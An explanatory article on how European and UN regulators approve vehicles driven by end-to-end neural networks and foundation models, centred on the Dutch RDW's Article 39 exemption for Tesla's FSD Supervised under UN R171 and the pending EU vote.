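# Type approval and certification of vehicles driven by foundation models

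## What are these driving models, and how is a vehicle approved?

Type approval is a public authority's certification, before sale, that a type of vehicle or a system within it meets the legal requirements. Europe, Japan and many other countries use it for brakes, lamps and seat belts, and now also for software that steers. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that a car complies, and the regulator checks afterwards instead of certifying the car in advance.

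Both arrangements were developed for machines whose makers could state beforehand what each part would do. Driving software used to fit that description fairly well. Carmakers are now replacing much of it with one large neural network that learned to drive from recordings, and some existing requirements do not suit such a network.

### One braking decision in two architectures

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h along a street lined with parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead.

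A modular system deals with the pedestrian in stages, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with a laser) into a list of objects. One entry might be a pedestrian 25 metres ahead and two metres to the right of the car's path, walking left at 1.4 metres a second. Prediction software calculates that the pedestrian will enter the path in about 1.4 seconds, and that the car at its present speed would arrive about 0.4 seconds later. Planning software then picks a trajectory, here a steady deceleration of about 4.4 metres per second squared, which stops the car three metres short. Control software turns the trajectory into brake pressure.

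An inspector can read each of these hand-overs. If the car braked too late, the inspector can tell from the log whether the pedestrian was missing from the object list, was listed with the wrong speed, or was listed correctly but the planner chose a bad path. The inspector can also test one part alone, for instance by running the perception software on ten thousand pictures of pedestrians at dusk and counting the misses. Fixed interfaces also let engineers verify each module against its own specification, and later replace one without verifying the whole system again (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*).

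Modular systems are somewhat harder to inspect than this suggests. The perception module is usually a neural network itself, so the inspector can see that it missed the pedestrian but not why. Ullrich and colleagues also point out that modules increasingly feed back into one another, since what the pedestrian does next depends partly on what the car does. The car can then behave badly even when every value passed between modules is permissible.

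An end-to-end driving model receives the same street as camera images and returns a path or control commands. The research model described in Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) predicts roughly the next six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Braking for the pedestrian would appear as a run of accelerations near −4.4. The model computes these numbers from the pixels through many layers of learned values to which no engineer assigned a meaning. Some combination of those values may well correspond to "pedestrian", but the basic design doesn't require it.

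That leaves the inspector with the input, the output and the relation between them. The inspector can replay the scene with the pedestrian removed, wearing a dark coat or appearing half a second later, and see whether the braking changes. These experiments cover only the scenes someone thought to try. End-to-end systems may be simpler and have fewer components, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies their lack of interpretability as a particular difficulty.

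*ADAS L2 developments* (2026), a slide presentation by Ramon Gouweleeuw and Harm Jan Mostert of the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, gives two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet all of UN R171, the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems. Binding the model to a specific limit is sometimes impractical, and traditional tests assume a repeatability that the model may not offer. A hand-built planner can contain a legal limit as a line of code. Since a trained network has no such line, engineers can instead train it to stay within the limit and measure how often it does, or they can add separate software that checks its output.

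### Why makers accept the loss

Rare situations are the main reason for using end-to-end models. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that possible traffic scenes are effectively unlimited, so writing a rule for each odd case is impractical. An end-to-end model instead learns how to respond, commonly in two phases. It first imitates recorded human driving, so it behaves naturally in ordinary traffic but is weak where recordings are sparse, such as when pedestrians step out at the last moment. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model drives through rare or synthetic scenes and receives a numerical reward that favours safety margins and smoothness. Nebot and Berrio Perez are optimistic about this approach, but concede that reward design and the simulator's realism limit how far the gains carry over to real roads.

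Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, makes a related argument, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His examples are small value judgments, such as whether to drive round a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, which programmers find hard to write down but a network can learn from human drivers. With this approach, how late the car brakes for the pedestrian depends on which recordings the developer selected and how it set the rewards, so an assessor who examines only the finished vehicle misses a good part of the design.

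"End-to-end" is a looser term than the contrast so far suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, describes it as a training strategy, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Error signals run backwards through the whole network, which may still consist of distinct modules. An authority therefore learns little from the label alone. It needs to know which intermediate results the model outputs and whether anything checks them.

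### What pretraining and language add

A foundation model is trained on broad data before being adapted to a particular task. For driving, developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, defines a vision-language-action model as a model of this kind with an added component that predicts driving actions. Alpamayo-R1 is built on Cosmos-Reason, which Nvidia had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Only 24,700 of the video samples were curated for driving, and Nvidia later added 100,000 more driving samples.

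Developers hope foundation models will add general knowledge that is scarce in driving logs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would carry on, but the language-trained component can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

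A model that uses language also gives the inspector a written explanation to read. Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1 on short explanations, each tied to a decision from a fixed list, such as "yield", which means slowing or stopping to give priority to pedestrians and others. Faced with the person behind the van, the model would first write that it is yielding and to whom, and then produce the trajectory. The explanation may not give the real cause of the braking. In Nvidia's own simulations, the model had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only trajectories, and left the road 35% less often.

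The survey distinguishes single models that reason and act together from dual systems, in which a slower language component advises a faster driving component. Waymo chose a dual system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too weak in spatial awareness. The objection about speed may weaken as hardware and models improve. Nvidia reports 99 milliseconds from input to trajectory in road tests, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

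Pretraining also lengthens the supply chain. Part of Cosmos-Reason's driving data is reasoning taken from the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1, and Nvidia used another outside model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, to label driving clips automatically. A carmaker that builds on such a model is responsible for behaviour that it only partly trained.

### Systems in use, and what is public about them

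Tesla's FSD Supervised is the best-known end-to-end system in private cars. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it became end-to-end with version 12, released in 2024, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. Most of the public information about its design comes from Elluswamy's talks and posts, which explain the principle and the development tools in fairly general terms.

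Wayve, a London company, trains one foundation model for the whole driving task. On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering supervised rides in London in electric Ford Mustangs (Wayve, 2026). Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

Waymo discloses more than either. One component of its foundation model fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and another is a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. A separate onboard validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. For the pedestrian behind the van, an inspector could check whether the person appears among the objects and whether the validation layer passed the plan. This is an advantage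 over a model with no readable intermediate stage. However, Waymo describes the validation layer as itself AI-based, so it needs evidence of its own, and the company has not explained in detail how the model represents objects internally.

Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA system in China on 22 September 2026. VLA stands for vision-language-action, but the name does not imply that the car produces a readable reason for its actions. NYU's *XPENG VLA2.0* (2025), the abstract of a company talk, describes a billion-parameter model that bypasses language and translates images directly into action. European authorities may have to deal with XPENG soon. Monika (2026), in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture*, reports road tests in Germany, the Netherlands and France,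 with the first European deliveries of XPENG's driver assistance system planned for the first half of 2027.

All of this concerns public disclosure, but an approval authority can demand documents that outsiders never see. RDW examined Tesla's system for more than a year and a half before approving it for Dutch roads.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Which rules apply depends on who is driving, and architecture has no bearing on that. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels:

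| SAE level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; any automatic intervention is momentary |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls speed; the human does the rest |
| 2 | The system does both; the human supervises throughout |
| 3 | The system drives within set conditions; the human takes over on request |
| 4 | The system drives within set conditions and brings the car to safety itself |
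| 5 | The system drives wherever a human could |

Here, "driver assistance system" means a Level 2 system, while Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system. For example, when Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025, it began service inside a mapped boundary and widened the boundary as data on local performance came in.

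Two details of the SAE scheme matter for approval. First, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer features at several levels. Second, the level depends on the role the design gives the human, not on what the system manages in practice. FSD Supervised can complete a whole city trip without the driver touching the wheel, but it is still Level 2 because the driver must watch throughout. RDW says that a vehicle with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. The trade term for systems like this, "L2++", is not part of the SAE scheme.

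Advertising further blurs the line between supervised and driverless systems. Wayve and Uber call their London rides autonomous, but Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, notes that drivers remain on board. XPENG uses the architecture behind its supervised system in robotaxis too, and has begun passenger trials with nobody in the driver's seat. A regulator may therefore have to assess closely related networks under two sets of rules, depending on whether a human driver is the safeguard.

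### Type approval step by step

In the European Union, a manufacturer applies to one national approval authority of its choice, with a file that describes the vehicle type or system. A technical service then examines the documents and tests representative vehicles. The technical service is a test body designated by the authority, or sometimes the authority itself. The authority reviews the results and grants or refuses the certificate. A finished car depends on many such certificates. The Dutch authority, RDW, alone issues about 50,000 a year for complete vehicles and components.

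An ordinary EU approval then holds in every member state without new tests. This mutual recognition makes the certificate valuable, and it explains why manufacturers care where they apply and why other governments care how strict the first authority was. An Article 39 exemption, which covers new technology that conflicts with existing rules, is at first valid only in the country that granted it, as with the Dutch approval of Tesla's system. It extends to the whole Union only if the member states vote for it.

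The certificate covers a vehicle type, and conformity of production is the process for checking that the individual cars sold match that type. Before approval, the authority checks that the manufacturer has adequate quality controls. Afterwards, it audits those controls and compares production cars with the approved type. For a brake disc, the concern is that manufacturing will drift from the specification. A neural network can be copied exactly, so every car with the same software version has the same driving model. The concern is then which version a car is running and how much it differs from the one the authority assessed.

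For learned systems, RDW has added steps to the classic approval sequence. Before the decision, Gouweleeuw and Mostert list an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of the safety concept, checks on the simulation tools, track tests and validation on public roads. Monitoring in service follows the decision. Compared with the classic sequence, more of the evidence concerns the manufacturer's organisation and methods, and less concerns the measured performance of one test car.

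Under American self-certification, the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, without applying for approval or receiving a certificate from a regulator. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. A new kind of driving software can therefore reach customers quickly if no standard forbids it, and much of the evidence about its safety comes from its use on the road. Under type approval, the same software may be delayed for years until there is a rule it can satisfy, even if it is safe.

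### The two UN agreements

Most of the technical rules behind these procedures come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva where governments negotiate vehicle rules with industry and consumer organisations present. Its working party GRVA, set up in 2018, drafts the texts on automated and connected vehicles and sends them to WP.29, where the parties to the relevant agreement vote on them.

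The 1958 Agreement serves countries that use type approval. Its parties include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They adopt UN Regulations by four-fifths of the votes cast. Each regulation sets technical requirements and an approval procedure, and a party that applies it must accept approvals that other parties have granted under it. UN R171 is one of these regulations, so an ordinary approval under it is valid well beyond Europe, but an EU exemption from it is not.

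The United States and China belong instead to the 1998 Agreement, as do the EU and Japan. This agreement produces global technical regulations, which contain requirements and test methods. They include no approval procedure or mutual recognition, because a country that uses self-certification issues no approvals for others to recognise. Adopting a regulation requires consensus. A government that votes in favour must then put the text through its own rulemaking process, which may end without a binding national rule.

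In June 2026 WP.29 adopted two texts on automated driving systems, one under each agreement. UN R185 is for type approval, and GTR 26 is for countries that self-certify. Supervised systems such as Tesla's remain under R171, regardless of which network they use.

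## How did the Netherlands approve an end-to-end driving system?

On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use on Dutch roads. The end-to-end system did not meet every clause of UN R171, so RDW used the exemption procedure in Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on vehicle approval. Nearly a dozen other EU countries have since recognised the decision, and the member states may vote on 15 December on whether to extend it to the whole EU. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

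### What UN R171 demands

The original English text of R171, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), describes the rules as technologically neutral. Its introduction distinguishes three wordings. "The system shall" means that the system must always meet the requirement, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" is used where the result may sometimes be inappropriate or unachievable. "Shall be designed to" is used where a requirement is hard to verify by driving the car, so the assessor examines the system's design instead, for example by analysing its control strategies.

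Requirements worded "shall aim to" suit an end-to-end model quite well. Compliance with "shall" is harder to demonstrate, because a developer can measure how often the model keeps within a limit but can't easily show that it always will. "Shall be designed to" is difficult to apply because it presumes a control strategy that someone can read, and most of the model's strategy lies in its trained parameters.

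The regulation took effect in September 2024. Its first set of amendments, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025), and was in force when RDW made its decision. WP.29 adopted the 02 series in June 2026, two months after the Dutch approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

The table lists five requirements that are awkward for an end-to-end system. The first four come from the 01 series, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in full, and the last comes from the original version. The right-hand column covers whether a developer could enforce the requirement with separate, conventional software, without changing the network.

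| Clause | Requirement | Could separate software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.7.2.4.10 | The system may start a manoeuvre on its own initiative only on a motorway, and only while it still requires hands on the wheel | Yes, but the car could then make no turn in a city unless the driver commanded or confirmed it |
| 5.3.7.2.4.2 | It may not start such a manoeuvre within 7 seconds of telling the driver to look at the road | Yes, with a timer |
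| 5.3.7.1.2.1 | In lane keeping, sideways jerk (the rate at which sideways acceleration changes) may not exceed 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second | Largely, by smoothing the steering, at some cost in quick reactions |
| 5.3.7.2.4.8 | The system may not start a manoeuvre that would take the car over a marking it must not cross | Only if that software can recognise the marking itself |
| 6.2.4.1 | A lane change may not force an approaching car to brake harder than 3 m/s² | Only if that software can measure the other car's distance and speed |

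The lane-change clause shows how exact these limits can be. Suppose the assisted car is travelling at 100 km/h and is about to move into the left lane, where another car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h. Under the clause, the approaching driver is assumed to start braking 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, at no more than 3 m/s². The gap must never be shorter than the distance the assisted car covers in one second, which is 28 metres at this speed. The approaching car closes in by about 3 metres before braking and another 12 metres while braking, so the gap must be at least 43 metres when the lane change begins. If the approaching car has not been in full view for a second beforehand, the assumed delay rises to 1.4 seconds and the minimum gap to 51 metres.

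A modular planner can calculate that figure from its object list and wait until the gap is large enough. An end-to-end model has instead learned from recordings what a large enough gap looks like, so its lane changes may be sensible on average but still include some with a gap of only 40 metres.

### RDW's two reasons for the misfit

Gouweleeuw and Mostert of the RDW doubt that a learned model can always be made to obey a specific limit. Human drivers, for example, cross a solid line to get around a broken-down van, and a model trained on recordings of their driving will tend to do the same. Engineers can penalise such crossings in training, but with a strict penalty the car may wait behind the van indefinitely.

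Gouweleeuw and Mostert's other reason concerns testing. The 01 series requires some systems to avoid a collision when the car ahead brakes or suddenly changes lane, and when a neighbouring car cuts in. A technical service can stage each event on a closed track and expect a conventional system to perform much the same on a second run. An end-to-end model responds to the whole image, including the light and the background, so small differences between runs may change when it brakes. A pass on an empty track may also reveal little about how the model would handle the same event in a crowded street. They therefore add a "driving behaviour exam" and proof of statistical relevance, and they compare the intention behind a test case with performance on real roads.

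The UN drafters have begun to address repeatability too. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a draft supplement that clarifies, among other things, what repeatability means for algorithms that are not rule-based (*UN R171: Proposal for a Supplement to the 01 series of amendments*, 2026). GRVA adopted an amended version in May and sent it to WP.29 for a vote in November 2026, according to the site's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

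### The exemptions that outsiders can and cannot see

RDW has published its general reasons, but not a list of the clauses from which it exempted Tesla. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, asked about the exemptions in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It wanted to know whether the rest of the system had met the 01 series and how far RDW had relied on the draft 02 series. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, answers neither question. It notes that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval, which limits what RDW can disclose.

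One exemption is fairly easy to infer from what the car does. RDW confirms that drivers need not keep their hands on the wheel, and ETSC describes the system as combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres in towns and on rural roads. Clause 5.3.7.2.4.10 rules this out for two reasons, because the car is not on a motorway and does not require hands on the wheel. The conflict has little to do with neural networks, since a modular system with the same abilities would have needed the same exemption.

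Speed is another likely conflict between Tesla's system and R171. The regulation's original text forbids a setting that lets the driver choose a default offset above the detected speed limit, and Tesla's system at one stage allowed an offset of up to 50%. RDW may have exempted Tesla from this clause or interpreted it differently. A speed cap is among the easiest limits to enforce outside the network, so the argument that a learned system cannot obey fixed limits is weak here.

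Tesla would have needed an exemption even under the newer rules. Under the 02 series, a car may start manoeuvres by itself with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, and with hands on the wheel on all other roads (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Tesla's approval also allows such manoeuvres with hands off the wheel in cities.

### Article 39 and the road to approval

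Gouweleeuw and Mostert reproduce the three conditions that Article 39 sets for an exemption:

1. The application states why the new technology makes the vehicle or system incompatible with the rules.
2. It describes the safety and environmental implications, and the measures that ensure at least the level of safety and environmental protection that the waived requirements provide.
3. It includes test descriptions and results that prove this equivalence.

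If an application meets all three, the authority "shall grant" the approval. This wording leaves the authority little room to refuse on the grounds that hands-off driving in cities is undesirable, although a large part of the critics' dispute is about whether it is.

The second condition uses the waived requirement as its benchmark, which is odd for some clauses. Engineers can measure the comfort and control that a limit on jerk provides. But the motorway clause is a prohibition, which provides protection by ensuring that a human decides on every turn in a city. To match it, the manufacturer has to show that turns the system starts under a driver's supervision are as safe as turns the driver commands. RDW has not published how Tesla made that argument.

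Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe RDW's general procedure for such systems in five steps. RDW first compares the technology with the current regulation, and second defines the exemptions it needs. Third, it assesses the manufacturer's evidence for each exemption (data, studies and test reports). Fourth, it verifies that evidence through the simulation checks, track tests and road drives described earlier. Fifth, it makes its decision. Gouweleeuw and Mostert stress early contact between the authority, the technical service and the manufacturer because it strongly affects how long the process takes.

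In November 2025, Tesla announced that RDW had committed to approving the system in 2026, but RDW disputed this (Levin, 2025, *Tesla Claims Full Self-Driving Is Coming to Europe Soon. Regulators Say Nope*). RDW approved the system less than five months later.

Tesla was not the first carmaker to take this route. RDW points out that Ford holds an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. BMW also has an approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes. Ford's exemption covers a much simpler setting than Tesla's, since R171 defines a motorway as a road without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original R171 had a placeholder for hands-off rules but no rules. The 01 series contains some, so R171 now covers part of what Ford needed an exemption for.

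The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving BlueCruise and concluded on 31 March 2026 that drivers' overreliance on assistance had contributed to them. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* notes that several European countries already allow BlueCruise and that Europe has no equivalent of the US board to investigate how it performs there.

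### What evidence RDW used

RDW assessed Tesla's system for more than 18 months. In its June explanation, RDW reported over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised. The tests covered busy urban traffic, many types of road and different weather, including extreme conditions.

These figures describe different kinds of evidence. One car would have to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours. Unless RDW ran a large fleet, most of the distance must have come from Tesla's vehicles. The 1,000 runs are a smaller body of evidence but a more independent one, because RDW used its own equipment and could choose what to test.

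RDW says it checked how Tesla collected and analysed the data, assessed whether the data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistical analysis. This is a much closer check than an outsider could make, but the public has to trust RDW's review because neither the review nor the data is available.

RDW compared data from test vehicles that had driven in Europe with FSD Supervised against data from the most recent Tesla models without the system that comply with European safety rules. A comparison with the average European car would have attributed the benefits of younger vehicles and better brakes to the driving model. The baseline Teslas also have the emergency braking that EU law requires, so the comparison could in principle show what FSD Supervised adds to that braking.

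Differences between the drivers are harder to correct for. If trained staff supervised the test vehicles, they probably watched the road more closely than customers will after six months of uneventful commuting. A test fleet that spends more time in cities than ordinary owners do will also meet more pedestrians, which would make the system look less safe. RDW has not published how it corrected for such differences, or whether drivers in the comparison cars were using Tesla's older assistance features.

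RDW's public conclusion also became more cautious. In April, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, with almost the same reasoning, it called the system "at least as safe as" the others. RDW didn't explain the change in the June text. The later wording is closer to Article 39, which requires only equivalence. But it still compares the system with driver assistance systems in general, which doesn't quite match either the law or the data RDW described. Article 39 sets the waived requirements as the benchmark, and the data came from Teslas without FSD Supervised.

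Both versions attribute the result to driver monitoring, and neither claims the network drives better than another system would. RDW approved a learned model together with a monitored human driver, so its decision is weak evidence about how safe the model would be alone.

By the time of the June explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval took effect, or around 600 kilometres per car. RDW said they had done so "without any relevant incidents", but did not specify whether "relevant" matches R171's definition of a safety-critical occurrence, which is a collision with the system switched on that leaves someone in need of medical help or sets off an airbag or similar protection. A later section discusses how much such distances can prove statistically.

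### Speed, ice and the product name

Some objections concerned features that Tesla could change, and it has changed several. According to ETSC (2026), Sweden indicated in June that it might oppose recognition because of how the system handles speed limits. In letters to ministers that month, ETSC objected that the system by design lets drivers set it to exceed the limit. France and Germany also pressed Tesla. Tesla has since cut the maximum offset above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the highest setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. The system can still exceed the limit, so the change reduces but does not remove the conflict with R171's original wording.

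The name "Full Self-Driving" drew criticism because the car isn't self-driving. R171 forbids manufacturers from describing a system in ways that would mislead customers about its capabilities or level of automation. EVMagz, citing Reuters, writes that Nordic officials doubted that adding "Supervised" was enough. Tesla then renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving, which resolves most of this objection. Drivers who bought it under the old name may still keep their expectations, however.

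The same officials, from Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway, also questioned how the system would cope with icy roads. (Norway is outside the EU and has no vote.) RDW's reference to extreme weather is a partial answer, but it doesn't mention ice or give results by condition. ETSC had asked whether RDW tested the system in other member states and how it verified equivalent safety across different road environments. RDW's account refers only to driving "in Europe". This question is more pressing for a learned driver than for a headlamp, because the driver's skill on snow-covered markings depends on whether its training data contained enough examples of them.

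### Can the driver supervise it?

ETSC's central objection is that people become worse at supervising an assistance system the more capable it appears, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. RDW replies that sensors monitor the driver's gaze and check that the driver's hands are free to steer. The system warns inattentive drivers and temporarily locks them out if they remain inattentive. Tesla has tightened the monitoring since the approval.

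R171's introduction supports much of ETSC's point. It states that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and to supervise it less over time. It also states that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is elsewhere. A driver who looks at the road while thinking about work therefore passes the check.

The regulation's time limits are also long compared with the time available to react to a sudden hazard. Under the original version, the system must tell the driver to look at the road after at most five seconds of looking away. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 70 metres in that time. Even an attentive driver can do little about the pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. Under the 01 series, manufacturers must assume that a driver with hands off the wheel needs at least one second to respond to an urgent alert and take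 the steering, unless they can show that other measures keep the car controllable. After one second, the car is 11 metres from the pedestrian but needs 12 metres to stop under full braking at 8 m/s². The driver can correct a wrong turn or a slow drift out of the lane, but in emergencies like this one, safety depends mainly on the model and the separate emergency braking.

ETSC also disputes RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes to road safety. It cites research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that mandatory crash-avoidance technology already prevents. This research covers other systems on American roads, so it does not refute RDW's finding about Tesla, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for the data behind it. In April, ETSC asked RDW for the measured effects of hands-off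 driving on reaction times and asked how the system handles a driver who is holding a phone. It also raised the American investigations of FSD. RDW's general position on American comparisons is that the US and European software versions are not comparable.

### Tesla's data and RDW's secrecy

Reuters challenged the evidence more directly. On 28 May, it published an investigation of Tesla's safety claims based on interviews with nine data labellers, a former self-driving engineer and others, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. On 15 June, Reuters reported that Tesla had presented misleading FSD safety data to European regulators. The Dutch minister of infrastructure answered questions in parliament the next day, and RDW issued its longer explanation afterwards.

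RDW's explanation does not mention Reuters, but it emphasises independent testing and verified data, which are directly relevant to the charge. Even if a company shows regulators a flattering comparison in a presentation, its approval file may still be sound if the authority collected or checked the data itself. RDW says it did both. Without access to the file, outsiders cannot confirm that the figures Reuters criticised played no part in the decision.

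Commercial confidentiality is a legitimate reason to withhold training methods or source code, but a less convincing reason to withhold the list of exempted clauses, which would reveal little about how the network works. Publishing the list would also help other governments, because a country that recognises the approval accepts those exemptions on its own roads.

Recognition also raises the practical problem of who analyses in-service data. At an EU working group on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would do this for the other countries that adopt its approval. RDW replied that if a situation arose in one of those countries, it would discuss it with the authorities there. ETSC wants a firmer arrangement, modelled on aviation, in which independent investigators examine a crash and share the findings with everyone who uses the same software.

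### The countries and the vote

Other member states may recognise a provisional Article 39 approval without waiting for an EU-level decision. Lithuania and Estonia did so first, and Greece's transport ministry announced a bill to do the same on 20 May. Belgium and Denmark followed on 10 June. The Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026).

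For the approval to apply across the EU, RDW had to submit it to the European Commission, which needs the support of the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where the member states vote. Authorisation requires a qualified majority of at least 15 states that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Most of the countries that have recognised the approval are small, and fifteen small countries would fall far short of the population threshold. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

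France was among the most vocal critics of the speed settings and driver monitoring in Tesla's system. It first said it would oppose the version then on offer, and in September it announced its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that France would vote in favour. His ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France and prompt attention to feedback from French drivers. The 12 countries that have accepted the approval at home have not necessarily promised to vote for it. If all 12 also vote in favour, Tesla still needs at least two more states and the required share of the population.

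The committee discussed the file at two earlier meetings without voting. In June, the Finnish transport agency expected a vote in October. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RDW later gave 1 December as the date of the next meeting, a Flemish ministry then said 7 December, and the Commission finally named 15 December. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that date to Reuters on 25 November (*EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, The Star, 2026). The draft agenda is the first to mention a vote, but only as a possibility, so the committee may again discuss the file without voting.

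The committee will vote on a modified version of the system that RDW approved in April. Tesla has changed the system's speed settings, driver monitoring and name, and *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed that EU-wide approval depends on further safety-related changes. A positive vote would let Tesla offer the system throughout the EU. According to Reuters, a rejection would invalidate the national approvals, including the Dutch one. This gives governments that have already admitted the cars a reason to avoid a rejection.

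### Why a yes would reopen R171

Article 40 of the same EU regulation requires the Commission, once it authorises an exemption, to immediately take the steps needed to adapt the rules that the technology conflicts with. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) explains that, in this case, the Commission would have to propose amendments to R171. The provision makes sense because, without it, Tesla would hold a permanent exception to a rule that still bound its competitors, and each of them would have to apply for its own exemption.

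ETSC argues that the two articles together turn a vote on one product into a decision about the future of assisted driving, taken in a committee that meets in private. It asked the Commission to hold public discussions and to call a vote only after they reach consensus. Gouweleeuw and Mostert, by contrast, say that Article 40 opens a public discussion with all stakeholders after the approval. By then, cars with the system would be on roads across the Union, and the discussion would be more about how to write the new rule than whether to have one.

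ETSC's argument is strong on procedure but somewhat overstates the legal effect. The Commission can propose an amendment, but adopting it takes four-fifths of the votes cast by the parties to the 1958 Agreement. Several governments are hesitant. Britain and Japan have said they want to pause work on R171. When GRVA discussed the draft 02 series in January, China and Norway asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe, and Norway worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres brought assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171: Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) records the task force chair's reply that each new series added uses and was not a response to safety deficiencies. The task force has since paused its work until stakeholders bring it concrete proposals.

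An amendment based on the Tesla exemption would have to at least permit hands-off manoeuvres in cities and accommodate systems that cannot guarantee they will stay within a fixed limit. The first is a policy choice, which the drafters could write into the existing clauses for any kind of software. For the second, which is harder, they could change some requirements from "shall" to "shall aim to", or replace individual limits with a permitted rate of violations and a method for measuring it. To choose between these options, the other governments would need to know which clauses RDW waived and what evidence it accepted instead.

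## What do the UN and EU rules for driverless vehicles require?

R171 applies only while a human supervises the car. For vehicles that drive themselves, WP.29 adopted UN R185 and GTR 26 on 24 June 2026. Under both texts, an assessor judges a driving system mainly by the manufacturer's processes and safety argument. A carmaker can therefore apply with an end-to-end model without seeking an exemption for its architecture. But R185 is not yet in force, and GTR 26 applies only where a government writes it into national law. The EU has had its own regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

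### R157 and its numerical limits

UN R157, the older regulation on automated lane keeping, instead sets numerical limits and pass/fail tests. Its drafters could do this because the task is so narrow. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway until they prompt the human to take over. Later versions also cover lane changes.

Part of R157 models how a competent driver would brake. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements a version in which this reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², with the braking increasing at no more than 12.65 m/s³. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car cuts in at 70 km/h. The reference driver would close in by about 6 metres before braking and another 8 metres while braking, so it would need a gap of about 14 metres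 to avoid a crash. The reference driver would therefore also crash if the gap were 10 metres, but a system that crashes when the gap is 20 metres has done worse than the reference driver.

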